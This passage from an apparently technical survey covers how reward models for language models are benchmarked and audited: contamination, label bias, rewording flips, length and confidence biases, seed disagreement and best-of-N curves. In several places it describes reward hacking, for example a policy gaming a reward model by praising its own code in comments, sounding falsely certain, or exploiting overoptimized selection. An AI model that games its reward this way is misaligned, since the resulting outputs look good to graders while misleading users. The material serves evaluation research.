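*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts requests that real users sent to chatbots into 49 scenarios and gathers answers from 14 language models. GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good response to each request should have, then graded the responses on a five-point scale. The benchmark contains more than 18,000 pairs of responses with different grades, excluding pairs whose grades differ by 2.5 or more because they would be too easy. It also includes lists in which one winner faces at least two worse responses, and a reward model gets credit only if it ranks the winner above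 all of them. On helpfulness, GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of pairs but only 63.9% of lists.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones. The reward model has to score the correct solution highest, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The researchers had found that a reward model could do well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs just by preferring shorter solutions, because people, who tend to skip steps, wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. In RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrites the correct solutions, which makes them look more like the incorrect ones.

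*AceMath* (2024) notes that accuracy on the RewardBench problems had passed 95%, while most reward models get about 30% or less on RewardMATH. The stricter rule, that the correct solution must beat all nine incorrect ones, explains only part of this drop. A model that won each comparison 95% of the time, independently, would beat all nine $0.95^9 \approx 63\%$ of the time. The real figure should be higher, because comparisons that share a correct solution tend to succeed or fail together. At least half of the drop must come from the responses themselves, and the loss of the shortcut is a likely reason.

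The ranking changed too. Kim and colleagues report that one of the top reward models on RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Most judge models scored close to zero because they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same grade.

Success on a mathematics suite may mostly reflect an ability to solve the problems. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open language models and found a correlation of 0.83 between their accuracy on a mathematics test and their RewardMATH scores. Such scores are useful for choosing a model to grade mathematics, but they provide little evidence of how the same model would judge advice or fiction.

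### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a suite of 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased requests from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Items | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Source of the labels |
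|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them deliberate | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | Checking programs, then people |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote among model answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a risky request badly | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
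| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different prompt | The way the responses were generated |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are right | People |

One Math item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response says acute and scalene, and the other three say obtuse. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response a score of 1.4 and the incorrect ones 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2. It gets two of the three comparisons right, but it would select a wrong answer, so it gets no credit for the item.

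Ties tests how a reward model treats answers that are equally good. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives three correct answers 2.0, 1.8 and 1.1, and two wrong ones 0.7 and −0.5. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, so the model passes the accuracy part of the score. The other part compares two distances:

$$\underbrace{1.1 - 0.7}_{\text{lowest correct} \,-\, \text{highest wrong}} = 0.4 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{2.0 - 1.1}_{\text{spread of correct answers}} = 0.9$$

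The model fails this part because the gap is smaller than the spread. A policy trained on these scores could gain more by switching from one correct color to another than by replacing the highest-scoring wrong answer with the lowest-scoring correct one. The policy would probably learn to give the same color every time. If the correct answers had scored 2.0, 1.9 and 1.6, the gap would be 0.9 and the spread 0.4, and the model would pass both parts.

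The final score is the plain average of the six domains, so one Ties item counts almost five times as much as one Focus item.

### How high scores are now

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The table gives examples from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 report from Skywork AI, which publishes open reward models. The last two rows are Skywork's own models. The company trained the first of these two on 26 million selected preference pairs, and the second on the same pairs plus some it had initially rejected, with the labels of the rejected pairs reversed.

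| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 86.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 89.3 |

Some of the 20-point fall comes from having three wrong responses instead of one. A model that wins 95.1% of single comparisons would win three independent ones 86% of the time, but INF-ORM scored 76.5%. The remaining 10 points or so must come from harder or less familiar material. Precise instruction following was especially difficult, and INF-ORM scored only 41.9% on it.

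These suites are still in use in late 2026, and published scores are not far above those from 2025. Among the scalar reward models and judges trained to reason that are compared in *Skill-RM* (June 2026), Skywork's 8B model still has the highest scores on RewardBench 2 (84.1%) and RM-Bench (92.8%). *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) evaluates on five suites, including RewardBench 2, RMB and RM-Bench. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still uses the original RewardBench.

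The original RewardBench is now nearly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to 100% for it to separate them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer suites did not consistently improve. Sixteen of the top 20 RewardBench models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard contained fewer independent successes than it seemed to.

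Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions agreed more closely for models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also suspect that part of the progress on standard suites is overfitting.

The reported correlation between two suites can also depend heavily on which models were compared. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and a suite of human votes from Chatbot Arena, but three of their 17 reward models were deliberately bad. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.46. Zhilin Wang points out that the correlation between the same two suites was only 0.03 among the stronger models in Skywork's comparison. Both suites can identify a broken reward model, but they often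 rank the good ones differently.

### Overlap between training data and test prompts

A reward model may do well on a suite because its training data included the prompts. The best-documented case involves Skywork's first dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, which several top models on RewardBench were trained on. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert searched the dataset for runs of at least seven words that also appear in RewardBench prompts. His counts add up to 673 matching prompts, about 23% of the suite, including 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts. Some matches may be stock phrases, but others are clearly the same prompt.

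The overlap with the test seems to have been accidental. Skywork had included prompts that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote through Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation and lets it write the user's request. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained the model on some of the test's prompts, which it then reproduced. Developers who add model-written prompts to a dataset can therefore contaminate it without looking at the benchmark.

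Lambert added a warning to the leaderboard for models trained on this data, and Skywork released a second version without the overlap. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports 4,957 deleted pairs. An 8B reward model trained on the cleaned data still scored 93.1 on RewardBench, so the matching prompts were probably not the main reason for the high scores. But searching for shared words misses paraphrases and can miss multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

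The evidence about Skywork's newer models is less direct, because the company has not released their training data. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Zhilin Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which response is correct. Four Skywork reward models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The highest-scoring one, in the last row of the table above, lost 13.6 points and fell behind the version trained on less data.

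This suggests that the top model had learned something specific to JudgeBench's format. Wang says the test doesn't prove contamination, and 13.6 points is only 21 questions. Still, I would give more weight to the smaller-data version's 84.1% on RewardBench 2 than to the top model's 86.5%.

### Labels and responses from related models

When a language model supplies the labels, a suite partly measures agreement with that model. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* warns that having people verify the labels afterward does not remove the bias. GPT-4o ranked first overall on RMB, whose labels came from GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on helpfulness, so belonging to the labeler's model family does not explain all of the results.

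Label quality is a bigger concern at the top of RMB's scale. On a sample of 200 pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. If those annotators erred about 17% of the time, as those in the summarization project did, the earlier noise formula implies that GPT-4's labels are roughly 88% and 92% correct. A perfect reward model would then score about 90% on pairs, and less on lists, where one wrong label can make it fail the whole item. Skywork's top model scores 89.3% on pairs and lists combined. The estimate is rough, but a score that high probably means the model has learned some of GPT-4's own preferences.

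Requiring two labelers to agree helps, but it also discards items. Malik and colleagues dropped about 30% of their candidate Factuality items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed on them, and those were probably among the harder ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on the remaining items, even though it had agreed with the label on every one. The most likely explanation is that its judgment depends on whether the prompt asks for the most accurate response or the best one.

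The source of the responses can also introduce bias. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models slightly favored responses from their own base model or its relatives. A suite with responses from only one model family would give reward models built on that family a small advantage, so RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

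### Specialized suites

Some specialized suites keep the items fixed and change one feature. M-RewardBench, for example, tests RewardBench prompts in other languages. Malik and colleagues note that it shares its prompt pool with RewardBench, RM-Bench and reWordBench. Good results on all four are therefore weaker evidence than good results on four benchmarks with separate prompt pools.

In Personalized RewardBench, the two responses in each pair differ mainly in how well they suit a particular user. Ma and colleagues had people rate the responses from 1 to 5. Chosen responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 on the user's own criteria, and rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones. A reward model that ignores the user can use that difference to pick the chosen response,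 so accuracy above 50% is not by itself evidence of personalization.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026), which deals with writing, compares a reward model's ranking of several responses with a reference ranking instead of using pairs. This gives credit for ordering the middle responses correctly, which matters when training uses every score and not only the highest.

### Before trusting a leaderboard rank

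The first check is whether the scores come from the same test. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each best-of-four item in RewardBench 2 into three pairs. The triangle example would then earn two points out of three, instead of zero out of one, and guessing would earn 50%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and uses 100 items from each of the other domains for development. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that its judge's results on RM-Bench are not directly comparable with those of scalar models, because the judge compares responses in pairs. Papers can also describe a suite incorrectly. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, for example, swaps the sizes of RewardBench's Safety and Reasoning sections.

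Small differences in rank are often due to chance. For Skywork's 8B model, the margin of error is about 2 points on the RewardBench 2 average and about 7 points on precise instruction following, which has only 160 items. Its 2-point lead over LMUnit, the runner-up in Malik and colleagues' results, could therefore be chance. A paired test on the individual items would be a better check, but leaderboards rarely report one.

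A reader should also check whether the training data is public, whether anyone has searched it for test prompts, and whether the developer used the suite to make decisions during training. Zhilin Wang recommends that leaderboards mark which models have open data and that some suites keep their test items secret. Until these practices are adopted, a suite released after the reward model is the safest choice.

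Finally, if a reward model is meant for a specific task, its domain scores matter more than its average. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on two datasets. The model trained on Skywork's data had the higher average, 66.7 against 63.5, largely because it scored 93.7 on Focus while the other model scored 71.3. But it scored 62.9 on Factuality, compared with 74.3 for the other model. A developer who wants to reduce factual errors should start with the other model, despite its lower average.

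## Checks that need no preference labels

An evaluator can sometimes know that a change shouldn't affect a response's quality without knowing how good the response is. For example, "Shark and dolphin" is as good an answer as "Dolphin and shark" to a request for two sea animals. If such a rewording of two responses reverses which one a reward model prefers, the model must be wrong about one version of the pair, whatever the true reward is. Other changes should move the score in a known direction, as when inserting an arithmetic error into a correct solution should lower its score. These checks need only rewrites and extra scoring, so an evaluator can run them on responses from the policy that will use the reward model.

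### Rewording and reformatting

Suppose a rewrite turns the prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ into $\tilde x$, $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde y_2$. A consistent reward model keeps the responses in the same order:

$$r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \iff r(\tilde x,\tilde y_1) > r(\tilde x,\tilde y_2)$$

Few rewrites preserve a response's quality exactly, so Wu and colleagues test whether the reward model still ranks two responses in the same order after both are rewritten. For example, quotation marks around a response make it slightly worse, but if both responses have them, the better one should still score higher.

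The flip rate is the share of pairs whose order changes, and computing it requires no labels. The pairs in reWordBench come from RewardBench and have labels, so Wu and colleagues report the drop in accuracy instead. That drop understates the instability because flips from wrong to right cancel flips from right to wrong. The accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 71% to 83% when they appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompts and responses. Its flip rate was therefore at least 12%.

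reWordBench has 28 transformations. Some use fixed templates, some imitate everyday noise such as typos, and others target code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues ran them on seven scalar models and three judges, all among the top open models on RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after eight of the changes for Skywork's 8B scalar model of the time and its 70B judge.

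| Change | Scalar model, 8B | Judge, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Neighboring-key typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 70B | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
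| "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the incorrect one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| The other program pasted after the final return statement | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

In the two rows with comments, calling both programs bad has no effect, but calling only the correct one bad usually reverses the ranking, so both models give the comments more weight than the code. A policy could exploit this by praising its own work in comments. The mathematics row exposes a flaw in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. The models had probably learned to favor the box.

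Paraphrasing is the most relevant change for a policy that can word an answer in many ways, and it lowered the reward models' accuracy by roughly 8 to 16 points. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because Llama can accidentally change the meaning, for instance by correcting a mistake in the rejected response. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

The scalar model with the highest original accuracy also lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Even when the order of a pair stayed the same, the scores often changed a lot, which could destabilize policy-gradient training.

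Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and a paraphrase of it. On Chat Hard, the average accuracy drop fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and most of the gain came on transformations the model had never trained on. When they used reward models to select responses or choose training examples, a judge preferred the new model's results up to 59% of the time, so consistency seems to have practical value. But accuracy on the original Chat Hard pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. A reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly consistent, so a flip rate is useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

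### Length, hedging and style

Length is harder to test because it is often unclear how it should affect the reward. A longer answer may contain more useful information or just more padding. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. For each question, it uses a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a padded version of the correct one, which average 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. Padding should not change how often the reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one.

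The tests covered three of Skywork's V2 models, an 8B model from Malik and colleagues, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. The DeBERTa model was no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually chose the correct solution once that solution was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. An evaluator who looks only for a bias toward long responses would miss a bias toward short ones.

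Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Writing $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for added uncertainty, a reward model that can tell right from wrong should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five models violated the last inequality by giving wrong answers higher scores when those answers sounded certain. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for sounding certain.

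Where there is no right answer, people's choices can show how strong a preference is reasonable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on responses rewritten to add length, jargon or vagueness. The skew toward longer versions was 60.1% for reward models and 33.7% for people, and the skew toward jargon was 47.5% for reward models and 20.9% for people. This check needs some human votes, but far fewer than a general preference test, because each pair isolates one feature.

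An evaluator must suspect a bias before testing for it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates the search for biases to test. It generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs, then used rewrites to filter them. Six remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious language.

### Correlation within prompts

Rewrites show whether length itself changes the score. To see whether selection will favor long responses, an evaluator can sample several responses to each prompt, compute the correlation between length $\ell$ and score $r$ separately for each prompt, and average the results over $n$ prompts:

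$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_j\big(\ell_{ij},\, r_{ij}\big)$$

Here $i$ indexes prompts and $j$ indexes the responses to each one. A pooled correlation treats all responses as one list and can have a very different value.

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 200, 350 | 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 250, 400, 550 | 1, 2, 3 |

The correlation is 1 within each prompt, and the reward model always picks the longest response. The pooled correlation is exactly 0, because the prompt with longer responses has lower scores. Adding 2 to all three scores for prompt B changes no choice between responses but raises the pooled correlation to 0.77. Preference data doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, so a pooled correlation is partly arbitrary.

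Longer responses to a prompt may be better, so a positive within-prompt correlation between response length and reward-model score doesn't prove length bias. If padding a response also raises its score, bias is the more likely explanation.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when developers correct a bias and check only the pooled correlation. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) had reported consistent improvements from estimating the average score at each response length and subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used, and used each model to choose among 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model.

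On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the correction appears to work when judged by the pooled correlation but not by the within-prompt correlation. The average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while that of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The last column below shows how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choices to the original model's, after adjusting for length.

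| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Malik and colleagues' 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

Three models went from favoring long responses to favoring short ones, probably because the pooled fit attributed differences between prompts to length, so the method subtracted too much. The effect on win rates was small, but on mathematics problems the share of correct solutions chosen by Malik and colleagues' model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' own method, which removes a direction associated with length from the model's internal features, did better, moving all five AlpacaEval correlations toward zero and improving the win rate for four of the models.

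That experiment did not measure other biases. The evidence that pressure moves from one bias to another comes from a separate test with one reward model, Skywork Llama 8B. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3B policy on the reward model's score minus a length penalty, with four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths.

| Measure | No penalty | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
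| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-ended factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and more often wrong. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untrained policy's levels, so the training alone did not cause the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. The rise in confidence is small and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

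They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. In their construction, the reward model adds three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and quality in the starting policy's responses, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty. Removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's average quality by $-\rho/\beta$. The correction therefore lowers quality if the starting policy's longer responses tend to be better and raises it if they tend to be worse, but the fixed test gives the same result in both cases. The same formula gives the change in average confidence when $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence, so confidence rises if the starting policy's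 shorter responses tend to be more confident.

None of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects several biases at once and reports average gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks, but a developer would still need to check how the corrected reward model changes the policy's responses.

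### Disagreement between reward models trained alike

Another check compares reward models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. If two models disagree about a pair and one response is better, exactly one of the models is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. For example, two models that disagree on 30% of pairs must be wrong on at least 15% of pairs on average.

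Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Within each group, accuracy on held-out human preferences had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be between nearly tied responses, and random choices would differ 94% of the time. But each model also scored the others' top choices much lower than the models that picked them did, and the models' rankings diverged further as a policy was trained on one model's scores.

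Disagreement between reward models can also serve as a warning signal during selection or training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models with different seeds and scored each response by the models' average minus a multiple of their variance. Measured against a gold reward model, this prevented overoptimization in best-of-N selection, even when 25% of the training labels were deliberately wrong. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that ten identically configured models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. A single response's score can vary between models just because their per-prompt constants differ, so evaluators should compare the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt.

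Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues because their reward models shared errors. After training on the average of five helpfulness models, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all gave these outputs high scores, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

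A simple error model shows why. Suppose each model's error in a score gap is a shared part $b$ plus an independent part with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ models then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

With $b = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and five models, the error is 1.05, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1. The spread between models measures only $\sigma^2$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for trained policies. When the models share a bias, a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

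Reward models can share errors because they share preference data or a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, even after controlling for the preference data. Comparing reward models with different bases and different data is therefore more informative than comparing models that differ only in seed, though people's habits could still introduce the same error into both datasets.

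### Running the checks

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the intended policy, and score them all. If the reward model is a judge, score some pairs twice to see how often its verdict changes without any rewrite.
2. Paraphrase and reformat both responses in each pair, then compute the flip rate. Read a sample of the flips to confirm that the rewrites kept the meaning, and look separately at pairs that originally had a large score gap, since flips between near-equal responses matter less.
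3. Make changes with a known direction, such as adding an error, padding a correct answer or stating a wrong answer more confidently. Count how often the score moves the wrong way.
4. Compute within-prompt correlations with length, formatting and expressed confidence. Compare the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the average response on the same features.
5. Train at least one more copy with a new seed, or borrow a reward model with a different base. Measure how often the two choose different responses, and read some of the high-scoring responses they agree on, because disagreement cannot expose a shared error.
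6. After correcting any bias, select new responses with the corrected model and measure length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting policies from different model families.

None of these measures has a standard pass mark. They are most useful for comparing candidate reward models on the same prompts and rewrites, with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole prompts.

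## Testing by selecting the best of many responses

Best-of-N selection shows a reward model's mistakes as bad outputs. The test requires no training, only prompts whose responses a program can check, such as math problems or coding tasks. RewardBench 2 scores correlate with best-of-N results, but a single score doesn't show the N at which a reward model stops helping.

### Drawing the curve

The evaluator samples a fixed pool of K responses to each prompt from the intended policy, checks them all for correctness, and scores each one once. The same pool then serves for every N up to K. Sort a prompt's responses from lowest score to highest, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the response in position $j$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, compute the average correctness of the reward model's choice over all possible subsets of N responses:

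$$\hat V(N) = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_K c_K, \qquad w_j = \binom{j-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{N}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that the response in position $j$ has the highest score in a random subset of $N$ responses. The other $N-1$ must come from the $j-1$ responses below it, so the weight is zero when $j < N$. Tied responses each get the average correctness of their group. The evaluator averages over prompts and plots the result against $N$, next to two reference lines. One shows the accuracy of random choice, which equals the policy's average correctness. The other shows the accuracy of always choosing the best available response, which equals the share of subsets containing at least one correct answer.

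Suppose a prompt has four responses, and the only correct one has the second-highest score.

| N | Random choice | Reward model's choice | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Selection helps at N = 2 because the correct response scores higher than two of the other three. As N grows, the subset is more likely to include the wrong response that scores highest, and at N = 4 it always does.

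The best available response is often far better than the selected one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama 3 8B solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. With thousands of samples per problem, at least one is correct for 98% of problems, but choosing the most common answer succeeds on only about 43%, which is less than a quarter of the possible improvement over 27%. A selector can also do well on one task and badly on another. Weaver, which combines the scores of many judges and reward models, picked a correct answer to 86–93% of problems in MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

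The curve is only as accurate as the checker used to label the responses. GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna 7B. Labels from such tests would therefore be least reliable for the strongest policies. Weak tests are also bad at selecting correct responses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of samples for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval is three or fewer, even ignoring the compute used for sampling.

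### How far selection moves the policy

Evaluators often replace N on the horizontal axis with the KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones, so that they can plot selection and training together. The usual formula, with natural logarithms, is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16, 3.17 at N = 64 and 4.55 at N = 256. Multiplying N by four adds less than 1.4.

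In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. Their proof assumes finitely many possible responses, no two with the same score, though Aminian and colleagues note that later work reaches similar bounds without requiring distinct scores. The formula is nearly exact if the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice, which requires $N^2\delta$ to be much less than 1 when no response has a probability above $\delta$. With only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For very short answers, such as a multiple-choice letter, it is safer to plot against N itself.

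### Why the top of the ranking decides the result

We can see what the curve depends on by replacing each score with its quantile $u$ among the responses the policy would write to the same prompt. A response at $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of them. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at quantile $u$.

A random response is equally likely to fall at any quantile. A response at quantile $u$ wins if the other N − 1 all fall below it, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N responses can be the winner, so the average quality of the chosen response is

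$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way, and Gui and colleagues built an audit on this setup.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves $V(N)$ the same. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error against the true reward is the wrong measure for best-of-N, because doubling the scores changes the error but not $V(N)$. They measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from the policy is better. If such disagreements are rare enough, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, but too large an N can still do harm.

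The weight $N u^{N-1}$ piles up near $u = 1$ as N grows. The top 1% of responses supplies a share $1 - 0.99^N$ of the winners, which is 15% at N = 16 and 92% at N = 256. A small flaw there can ruin the result. Suppose quality rises steadily with score until the last percentile, where it collapses:

$$Q(u) = \begin{cases} 0.3 + 0.4u & u \le 0.99 \\ 0.2 & u > 0.99 \end{cases}$$

| N | Winners from the top 1% | V(N) | V(N) without the flaw |
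|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The curve peaks at about 0.62 when N = 8. By N = 64 the selected response is worse than a random one, and by N = 256 it is less than half as good. The flaw hardly changes preference accuracy. If $Q$ is the probability that a response is correct, the reward model scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one 62.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% without the flaw. A test on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would probably not detect the difference.

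The problem would not show up in the reward model's own scores either. If ties are rare, the highest-scoring of $N$ responses outscores a new random response with probability $N/(N+1)$, or 94% at $N = 16$, even if the reward model assigns scores at random. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value.

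Results differ a little for judges that grade on a coarse scale, because many responses share the top grade. Iyengar shows that sampling more responses to a prompt then moves the success rate toward the share of top-graded responses that are correct. If only 60% of the responses that get a 10 are correct, the success rate can't rise much above 60% at any N unless responses with a lower grade are correct more often.

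Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. These are the only possibilities if $Q$ changes direction at most once. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve can't change direction more often than $Q$ does, but a $Q$ that dips and recovers near the top can produce a curve that rises, falls and rises again. If $Q$ rises once and then falls, the evaluator can stop at the first N where adding another response no longer helps.

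### Error tails

Whether quality collapses among the highest-scoring responses depends on what produces extreme scores. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and that half the responses are good (reward 1) and half are bad (reward 0). A score of 6 means either a good response with an error of 5 or a bad one with an error of 6. The probability that the response is good therefore depends on how likely an error of 5 is relative to an error of 6. The table gives the probability that a response is good at each score, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

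| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
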